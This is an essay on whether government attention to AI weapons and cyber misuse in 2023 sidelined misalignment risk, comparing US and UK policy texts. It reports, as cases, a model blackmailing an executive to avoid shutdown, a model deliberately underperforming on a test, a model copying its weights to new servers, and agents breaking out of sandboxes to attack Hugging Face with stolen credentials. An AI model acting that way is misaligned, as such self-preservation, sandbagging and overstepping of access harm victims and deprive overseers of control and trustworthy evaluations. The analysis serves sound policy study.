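# Whether Government Focus on AI Misuse Sidelined Misalignment Risk

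## Misuse, misalignment and loss of control as separate risks

An advanced AI system can do serious harm in two different ways. A person may use it to do harm, such as by designing a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Or the system may do something that neither its developers nor its users wanted. Governments addressed both dangers in autumn 2023, in a US executive order and in the international Bletchley Declaration. They focused mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

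Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that policymakers know about misuse and have started to act on it, but know less about misalignment. A stronger claim is that governments' interest in weapons and cyberattacks sidelined misalignment, making it a marginal priority for AI developers themselves. Whether that happened is hard to judge without keeping a few terms distinct.

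### The terms

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues or does something its developers and users did not intend. Musheno, for CSIS, describes a staged experiment at the AI developer Anthropic in which a model read fictional company emails and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown, though nobody had asked it to use blackmail. Shah and colleagues define misalignment more narrowly, as cases in which the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, in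 a loose sense of "knowingly". They classify unwitting harm as a mistake, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it does not know needs maintenance. The broader definition includes the grid accident, so the amount of "misalignment work" a developer appears to do depends partly on the definition.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A clear case would be a system that copied itself to servers beyond its developer's reach and kept running there after the developer switched off the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when it had the chance. But the models of early 2026 could not reliably manage other steps, such as passing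 the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The report lists three conditions for a loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Misalignment bears only on the second condition, so a badly misaligned system with weak abilities and no access to anything important could do little harm.

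Autonomy is the ability of an AI system to carry out long tasks without human help, and it implies no motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that agents (AI systems that act through software tools) still failed at everyday tasks such as booking a trip. It also judged long autonomous operation not yet feasible. That judgement was soon outdated. By July, agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, were keeping up an intrusion into another company's systems for days, partly by leaving notes for one another. Autonomy is useful to criminals and also makes a disobedient system more dangerous, so testing for it does not show whether a model obeys.

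Propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, as opposed to what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that can count money but prefers red, and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the system choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will.

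### Different evidence, different remedies

That small example also shows why the two risks call for different tests. In standard test theory, a test-taker of ability θ solves an item with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the probability changes around b, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity such as caution, where both too much and too little can cause failure, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, A·σ(a(θ − l))·σ(a(u − θ)), so that success peaks between a lower limit l and an upper limit u (A scales the peak to 1). They pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other and found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and that propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone.

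One paper describes its framework as the first formal one for measuring propensities in AI. The tendencies it measured were mild, such as colour preference and risk aversion, and far from defying an operator. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), covers more tendencies but still describes itself as a tool for future research. Capability testing is much further along.

A developer can judge the risk of misuse mostly by measuring a model's capabilities. In the process Shah and colleagues describe, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for a dangerous capability, sets a score at which misuse becomes possible, and tests whether the model reaches it. If it does not, the developer can argue that the model is safe from this kind of misuse because it lacks the ability. If it does, the developer tries to stop people from misusing it by training it to refuse harmful requests,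 watching for suspicious users, limiting the strongest capabilities to vetted customers, and guarding the weights against theft.

For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. The first is better supervision in training, so that the model does not acquire the wrong goals. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, with restricted permissions and constant monitoring. A filter that refuses weapons questions is part of neither, because it acts on what a user asks for, and a model may disobey its operator even when the request is innocent.

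### One break-in, twice

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers using leaked credentials and a software flaw the company doesn't know about. If a criminal ordered the break-in, as in Google DeepMind's example of a hacker, the developer has several chances to stop him: the model may refuse, a monitor may flag the account, or the account may lack access to strong hacking abilities.

Something close to the second version happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a demanding set of hacking exercises, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way onto the internet through an internal software store. They collected exposed user credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and used previously unknown flaws to run commands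 on its servers, looking for solutions to the exercises. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", so even the narrow, knowing sense of misalignment seems to fit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and counted roughly 700 agents attacking Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanging messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

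The technique is much the same in both versions, and a test of hacking skill would give the same worrying score. But that score would not measure how the agents behaved when they were stuck, which is what mattered in the second version. OpenAI reports that training had reinforced some attempts to probe for hidden files and evaluation code, and that agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before then, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

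Measures against criminal misuse would mostly have failed too, because there was no malicious customer to ban. OpenAI's own staff had set the hacking exercises, with safeguards deliberately lowered to see what the models could do. The company responded with tighter isolation, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning and stricter alignment requirements.

Still, the risks are not completely separate, because some safeguards against misuse may also detect misaligned behavior. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's reconstruction after its own failure, and detecting an attack is not the same as stopping it. But the claim is plausible, because a monitor that checks a system's actions for intrusions can detect one whether a user requested it or the system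 initiated it. A filter that checks only requests would miss an intrusion that no user asked for.

Preventing misuse also depends on alignment. Musheno describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which a model taking a chemistry test saw a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. The model concluded in its reasoning that it should get some answers wrong on purpose. A model that does this undermines the tests developers rely on to rule out misuse. But alignment and misuse prevention are also in tension, because a model that faithfully follows its user will faithfully follow a malicious one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible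 in principle. Some cases would involve both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights.

Whether the July break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. It was not one under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, because OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The break-in could be said to fit that description, because the agents acted for days before the company's security team understood what was happening.

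Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions, found no agreement among them, and proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. What happened in July 2026 probably counts as a deviation. The researchers also point out that an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control without any misalignment. The choice of definition affects policy, because officials who include deviations already have incidents to investigate, whereas strict loss of control has never happened.

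### Accident, misuse and structure

Much of the policy debate uses an older division of AI risk into misuse and accident, which *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described as already the prevailing approach. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and drew attention to the wrongdoer's motives and access. Accident meant harm from systems behaving in unintended ways, with a self-driving car crash as the typical example, and drew attention to engineers' competence and caution.

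They objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed a third, structural perspective, which considers how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation in turn shapes the technology. On one reading, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them, because interlocking timetables forced governments into hasty, all-or-nothing mobilisation. In Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018, the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

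Others have found the distinction between accident and misuse too blunt. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk), one commenter interpreted the post as arguing that negligence falls between the two, because nobody intends the catastrophe but calling it an accident seems to excuse the people who ran the risk. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that calling a product failure an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The DeepMind paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, keeps the categories of misuse and structural risk and splits the old "accident" category into misalignment and mistakes.

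The sidelining claim is structural. The idea is that what governments asked for changed what developers found worth doing, much as the threat of cancellation changed what Uber's engineers did about a brake. The claim doesn't depend on any official or company wanting dangerous systems.

### The claim as three links

Stated in full, the claim is a chain:

1. Governments preferred misuse harms to misalignment in what they asked about, tested and wrote into law.
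2. That preference reached developers and influenced their priorities.
3. Developers consequently gave misalignment less weight than they otherwise would have.

Each link in the argument can be true even if the next is false. The first, that governments focused more on misuse than on misalignment, is the easiest to check because governments leave behind texts, budgets and test agreements. Counting mentions of each risk is not enough, since a declaration can name loss of control without creating any duty to address it. Legal obligations, staff and commissioned tests aimed at weapons and hacking, with little comparable for misalignment, would support the link. Comparable duties and money for misalignment would undermine it. Tests of autonomy are ambiguous evidence because officials may order them with either risk in mind.

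To establish the second link, from government interest to developers' priorities, we would need to know how that interest reached developers and whether it came before their priorities changed. Good evidence would include a developer changing its list of risks after an official request, or staff testifying that government interest decided what they worked on. A shift towards misuse among developers who dealt closely with governments, but not among others, could also support the link. If developers had put weapons first before officials showed any interest, or had taught officials what to worry about, the influence ran the other way or came from a common source.

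Ease of measurement is another explanation to rule out. A score on a weapons-knowledge test is far easier to turn into a threshold than a model's tendency to disobey, so a company that had no contact with regulators might still have started with weapons risks.

The third link is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what developers would have done otherwise. The closest available evidence is trends in the staff and computing power devoted to misalignment, comparisons between companies, and decisions about whether to release a model. A decline in misalignment work as official attention to misuse grew would support the claim, unless commercial competition explains the decline better. Growth in that work would weaken the claim but not refute it, since the work might otherwise have grown faster. The link also depends on attention to safety being fixed, so that more for one risk leaves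 less for the other. Government interest in misuse may instead have brought money and standing to safety teams in general.

Much of the public evidence on developers comes from safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when one appears. These frameworks are a poor guide to a company's research. Shah and colleagues say that Google DeepMind puts its misuse strategy into practice through its framework, while its misalignment strategy begins with research on how to supervise AI systems well. Someone who read only the framework would therefore underestimate how much the company cares about misalignment, but reading only the research could lead them to overestimate it, because a research programme, unlike a framework's threshold, does not commit a company to holding back a model.

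## What developers and officials discussed before autumn 2023

### The UK strategy of 2021

Misalignment appeared in an official text two years before the weapons discussions of 2023. In September 2021 the UK government wrote, in a sentence near the end of its *National AI Strategy*, that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches or exceeds people in every relevant ability.

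In the next paragraph they listed deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure as present dangers. They did not mention biological weapons in the passage. The government wanted to protect the country both from "bad actors using AI" and from unsafe future versions of the technology, which is close to the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

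The government offered more on bad actors than on long-term risk. Ministers planned to use the National Security and Investment Act, which lets them intervene in takeovers of sensitive companies, against what they called a small number of potentially concerning actors. They promised a process for assessing long-term risk, including an evaluation of the government's own technical expertise. They also promised to work on preventing catastrophes, and even here they turned to national security and defence bodies as well as leading researchers.

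The long strategy mentioned misalignment in only one sentence, which does not amount to a programme. But British officials had evidently heard of the problem before ChatGPT was released, so ignorance of it cannot explain their later interest in weapons.

### Extinction and superalignment, May to July 2023

The most serious risks came up again on 24 May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement appears in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). According to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to existential threats, or threats to humanity's survival.

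Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the same three executives, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people signed it (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023), but no leader of Meta did.

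The sentence doesn't specify how AI would cause the extinction. It could cover a terrorist using AI to engineer a virus or an AI system escaping its makers' control. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, separated the two in the press release, counting malicious use among the immediate risks and warning that future AIs could themselves threaten human existence. The organisers probably kept the text vague on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they hoped to open up discussion. The statement was useful for that, but it didn't recommend any specific action to officials.

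OpenAI was far more specific on 5 July, though it was addressing researchers it hoped to hire. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who were to lead a new team, wrote that the company had no way to steer a potentially superintelligent system or prevent it from "going rogue", and that such a system might arrive within the decade. They said the usual training method relied on human supervision, and people could not reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves.

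They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people judge answers too difficult to judge alone, and study whether a model's training generalised to tasks that nobody could supervise. They would then search the model automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, they would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

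OpenAI promised this effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team later told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that. The company listed misuse among the subjects of separate, existing work. So in early July 2023 a leading developer's most conspicuous safety promise concerned misalignment, but OpenAI had not made it to any government, and no official could enforce it.

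### The White House commitments

Sixteen days later, on 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from OpenAI and six other companies, which JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more companies followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

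The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour, and to give "significant attention" to five things:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making weapons easier to develop or acquire;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with a reminder that defenders can use these too;
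- the effects of models interacting with other systems and using tools, including the capacity to control physical systems;
- the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

The weapons item is plainly about misuse, and the cyber item mostly is. Self-replication fits most clearly under loss of control, since a model that can copy itself is harder to switch off. Control of physical systems could fit under either, depending on whether a person or the model decides what to do with the machinery.

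However, the companies agreed to measure whether a model could self-replicate, and nothing on the list concerns what a model is inclined to do. Such a test would flag or clear a model based on whether it could copy itself, regardless of whether it was obedient. The text does not use the word "alignment", but the companies also promised research on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions, which might help with misalignment.

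The commitments therefore covered control, but the administration publicly emphasized other risks. The accompanying fact sheet, quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), named biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the most significant sources of AI risk. The commitments were also weak for every kind of risk. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and companies faced no penalty for breaking any of the commitments.

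### Amodei and the Senate

On 25 July Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. Privacy, bias and misinformation were short-term risks. In the medium term, two to three years away, AI systems might become good enough at science and engineering for people to use them to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. The long-term risks came from autonomy. As systems gained the power to act in the world, they might become harder to control, and at the extreme a powerful system could threaten humanity.

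He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, citing a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. He said that certain steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of 2023 could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that the models of 2025 or 2026 would supply all of it unless developers added safeguards. He described the findings only in broad terms, so readers of the testimony cannot check the extrapolation. He offered senators private briefings and reported that the officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results disturbing.

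Amodei was more tentative about loss of control. He thought the long-term risks were at least potentially real, but so "abstract and distant" that policymakers might do best to approach them indirectly, using nearer risks as practice. His proposed testing regime gave top priority to misuse of biology, cyber systems and radiological materials, which he considered both imminent and severe. He said testers "could" also measure whether autonomous systems were able to escape control, and mentioned that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was already working on such tests.

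He seems to have believed this, not just said it out of tact towards a Senate audience. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes him writing in January 2026 that biology was by far his greatest worry.

In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Amodei defended the order of priorities. He argued that without good measurement any rule would be a rubber stamp, and that a testing regime would be a "scaffolding" that let the government start with one danger and add others later, including autonomous replication. This is a reasonable account of how an institution might grow, and if it is right, attention to weapons would help work on control, provided the skills carry over. A body that can measure what a model can do for a terrorist is well placed to measure whether a model can copy itself, but it has learned little about how to tell whether a model would try to.

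Amodei also gave the senators a shorter timetable than the written version suggests. He told them that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, but perhaps not much more, which would not be long for a legislature.

The other two witnesses gave much more weight to the problem of controlling AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the senators, according to Hendrix, that severe harm could come from malicious people or from systems whose strategies were misaligned with human values, and he asked for research on countermeasures against "rogue" AIs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had worked on control for most of the previous decade, wanted a compulsory kill switch for any system that replicated itself or broke into other computers. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers.

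Senators also raised the subject without prompting. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened by citing the public's fear of an out-of-control, self-replicating machine and called for research to prevent it. He later asked whether the law should require "safety brakes" that could shut a system down, and Amodei agreed that it made sense. At this hearing a developer recommended addressing weapons first, which complicates any simple account in which officials wanted to hear only about weapons.

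Still, Blumenthal's first example of what a superhuman AI might do on its own was to develop a pandemic virus. His colleagues raised other concerns. Josh Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic and about chips from Taiwan, Amy Klobuchar about faked election videos, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Press coverage gave the most prominence to weapons, as in The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

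### Why misuse suited these meetings

Developers, outside biosecurity experts and officials all helped bring biology into these conversations, and it was an easier subject for a government to take up than the problem of controlling AI systems.

Part of the reason is that security officials are used to working against human adversaries. Amodei warned that bad actors might build their own AI, steal it from a company's servers or adapt a powerful open-source model. Governments have familiar ways to counter such people, including restricting the supply of chips and setting cybersecurity standards. In his second round of questions, Hawley turned to the supply chain and was soon discussing a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Misalignment involves no foreign enemy, and the most likely source of harm is a product of the company giving evidence. A developer can warn about misuse without blaming itself much.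 That incentive explains little of Amodei's own conduct, because he volunteered that AI systems were hard to control even where developers put safety first, and that strict testing might have to slow the whole industry down.

States also hold knowledge that companies need. Much of what matters about nuclear or biological weapons is secret, and a developer cannot tell whether a model's answer is dangerous without someone who knows the right answer. Amodei thought it natural for the government to take a lead in testing where it had specialised expertise. But expertise in controlling AI systems was mostly in companies, universities and a few small non-profits, and officials had no classified knowledge to add.

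Britain already had legal powers over suspect investors, and the United States had at least a precedent in a late-1990s law that made it illegal, in narrow circumstances, to share instructions for making bombs. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that the law does not seem to have been very effective. Russell and Bengio, by contrast, were asking for measures that did not yet exist, including a dedicated agency, licences for developers and forced recalls of systems that broke the rules.

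Above all, someone could demonstrate misuse in a meeting room. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. According to The Star, the chatbot gave accurate instructions and outlined which raw materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague carried them into a White House meeting on biological risks. The colleague was apparently Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him entering the White House grounds with a dozen tubes in a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube.

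The box was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Esvelt is an expert, the pieces were unassembled, and the hard part of making a weapon may be the laboratory work, which a chatbot cannot do for a novice. But officials could look at it, and they could also read about relevant experiments. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, responded to the July commitments by citing research showing that a system running on GPT-4 could plan and carry out scientific experiments, some of which involved synthesising chemical weapons (CNAS 2023).

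At the July 2023 Senate hearing, no witness could point to an existing misaligned superintelligence. The closest example was AutoGPT, software that turned a chatbot into a crude agent on the internet. When Blumenthal asked about it, Amodei replied that such systems were not yet particularly effective. Russell gave a better example in his opening statement. As Hendrix records, he said that social media companies had trained their algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms had learned to do it by manipulating users and polarising societies. These were real systems, familiar to the senators, pursuing a badly specified objective on an enormous scale. When Klobuchar returned to social media, she asked Russell why researchers' access to the platforms' data mattered for regulating AI.

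## The US executive order and the Bletchley Declaration compared

Three months after the Senate hearing, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park.

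The executive order put more emphasis on weapons and hacking, and the Bletchley Declaration put more on loss of control. This difference is a poor guide to what either text required anyone to do. A government can mention a risk, assign someone to work on it, or create an enforceable duty, and the two texts compare differently at each of these levels.

### How the order defined a dangerous model

Biden's order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers workers, privacy, civil rights and visas as well as catastrophic risks. Its safety provisions depend on a new category, the "dual-use foundation model". A model in this category has learned from broad data, mostly without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or need only easy modification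 to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. The drafters gave three examples of how a model could do that:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
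- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The executive order lists evasion of human control alongside chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so it did address misalignment risk. It also names deception, which was not among the five dangers in the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023.

The clause on control is narrower than it first appears, though. The whole definition concerns "high levels of performance at tasks", so a model qualifies if it is good at evading oversight, whether or not it is inclined to try. The clause also doesn't specify who does the evading. It would cover a model that hides its plans from its developer and, with some strain, a smuggler who uses a model to fool inspectors. The mention of "human control" makes the first reading more natural, but the sentence that closes the definition was clearly written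 with human misuse in mind. It keeps a model in the category even if the developer has added safeguards that "attempt to prevent users from taking advantage" of the unsafe capabilities. Such safeguards are important against a user who wants a weapon but do little against a model that is itself deceptive.

Other parts of the executive order are more even-handed. It defines red-teaming to cover "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse, and its opening principles call for AI systems that function as intended and resist misuse. But the most pressing security risks it lists in the same paragraph of the principles are biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers".

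### The tasks in the order

In section 4 of the order, Biden gave agencies instructions and deadlines, which the definition alone does not do. The table below lists each instruction in sections 4.1, 4.2 and 4.4 that names a CBRN, cyber, control or self-replication risk. Deadlines run from the date of the order unless the table gives another starting point. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards.

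| Provision | Agency | Task | Deadline | CBRN | Cyber | Control or self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Commerce (NIST) | Start work on guidance and benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity | 270 days | 1 | 1 | |
| 4.1(b) | Energy | Plan and build tools, testbeds and guardrails for nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats | 270 days | 1 | | |
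| 4.2(a)(i) | Commerce | Make developers report training plans, security measures and red-team results. Applies above 10²⁶ training operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 90 days, then continuing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.2(c) | Commerce | Propose rules making cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models that could serve cyberattacks | 90 days | | 1 | |
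| 4.2(d) | Commerce | Propose rules making foreign resellers of US cloud services verify their foreign customers' identity | 180 days | | 1 | |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security | Evaluate how far AI could help people make CBRN weapons, and report to the president | 180 days | 1 | | |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense | Commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies | 120 days | 1 | | |
| 4.4(b)(i) | White House science office | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 180 days | 1 | | |
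| 4.4(b)(ii) | Commerce (NIST) | Begin work with industry on technical specifications for screening | 180 days | 1 | | |
| 4.4(b)(iii) | Agencies that fund life sciences | Make buying from compliant suppliers a condition of funding | 180 days after the framework | 1 | | |
| 4.4(b)(iv) | Homeland Security | Develop stress tests for the screening, then report every year | 180 days after the framework | 1 | | |
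| **Total: 11** | | | | **9** | **4** | **1** |

The columns add up to more than eleven because two instructions name several risks. The table leaves out instructions that name no specific risk, such as the one telling NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming dual-use foundation models. Those guidelines could have covered control, because a model that evades oversight fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model. NIST could have included tests of deception but had no instruction to do so.

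The gap partly reflects how the drafters divided the work. Four of the nine CBRN tasks belong to a single project, screening synthetic DNA and RNA. Laboratories order genetic material from specialist suppliers, and a terrorist could in principle order the pieces of a pathogen, much like those Casagrande carried into the White House grounds. The science office was to set criteria for dangerous sequences, NIST to work out the technical details with suppliers, the funding agencies to steer their grantees towards suppliers that screened, and Homeland Security to check that screening worked. If those four tasks count as one, the totals are six, four and one.

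A wider count would again favour weapons and hacking. In section 4.3, Biden told the Treasury to report on AI-related cyber risks to banks, and told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try using AI to find flaws in government software. In section 4.7, he ordered a review of federal data that could help someone develop CBRN weapons. The closest those sections come to a control task is an assessment, repeated at least annually, of whether AI makes critical infrastructure more vulnerable to "critical failures", physical attacks and cyberattacks. A critical failure could come from an AI system's own behaviour or equally from ordinary bad engineering.

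The tasks also differ in depth. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to tell the president by a fixed date which types of model might pose CBRN risks and recommend how to regulate their training, release and use. None of the instructions in the table required the same of anyone for AI systems that deceive their overseers. Biden's instruction to prepare the national security memorandum issued in 2024 did not mention such systems either. He wanted the memorandum to cover the government's own military and intelligence use of AI and the threat from adversaries' use of it.

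### What developers had to report

Only section 4.2(a) of the executive order placed a direct legal requirement on the companies that build frontier models. Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from companies for national defence. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it, who held the finished model's weights and how they guarded them, and how the model performed in red-team tests.

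Until NIST had written its testing guidance, the companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws and ways to exploit them, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". These subjects closely follow the voluntary commitments of July. Loss of control has roughly the same prominence as weapons in this list, since self-replication is a separate item.

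However, the order only required companies to report. It did not require them to test whether a model could copy itself, so a company that had never run that test had nothing to report on it. The order did not require tests for biological weapons risks either, but the Energy Department was building its own tools in that area. The list of four subjects was also temporary, since reports would follow NIST's guidance once it was published. The only mention of self-replication among the eleven tasks was therefore in an interim provision.

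The thresholds were also interim, because the Commerce Department was meant to replace them with its own technical conditions. The general threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and the one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster running at that speed would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

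The lower threshold has a plausible rationale, since a small model specialised in biology might help someone make a weapon even if it could not hold a conversation. The drafters set no lower threshold for systems built to act on their own, perhaps more because they didn't know how to set one than because they were indifferent to the risk. Officials can recognise biological training data, but in 2023 nobody could name a type of data or an amount of computing that identified a model likely to escape control.

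The Commerce Department carried out the order through its Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls. The bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, according to a September notice in the Federal Register (2024). In the notice, officials proposed making the reports quarterly and explained why they wanted each kind of information. They were concerned about unintended behaviour, since products containing these models might act unpredictably and cause dangerous accidents. But they discussed the red-team results, including those on self-replication, in a passage about foreign adversaries and non-state actors who might use the models to develop weapons. They wanted the information to help the government counter dangerous capabilities and prevent theft or misuse.

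Officials thus included a model's ability to copy itself in an argument about enemies. They may have done this for legal convenience, since they had to tie every demand to national defence to use the Defense Production Act, and citing an enemy is the obvious way to do that. The bureau planned to keep the reports confidential, so outsiders could not have learned from them whether any company had tested for self-replication.

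### The two risks at Bletchley

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, said the summit would focus on two risks, misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national policies and existing international efforts, such as those of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

Loss of control made up half the agenda, compared with one task in eleven in the American order. But the officials described misuse much more vividly. They wrote that AI might help a bad actor with biological attacks, cyberattacks or interference with critical systems, and they warned of loss of life. They covered loss of control in a single phrase about risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions", and gave no example.

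The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which countries agreed on 1 November, names intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of substantial risk. The second refers to misalignment more directly than anything in the order's definition, because it concerns systems that fail to do what people want. The signatories also warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm that could be "either deliberate or unintentional".

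The signatories then wrote that they were especially concerned about "such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and where AI might amplify others such as disinformation. Read literally, "such risks" includes an uncontrolled system that breaks into a network on its own initiative, which fits OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fairly well. But people worried about misuse were already discussing these subjects, and the signatories did not single out any subject specific to control, such as agents that work unsupervised or AI systems that help build their successors.

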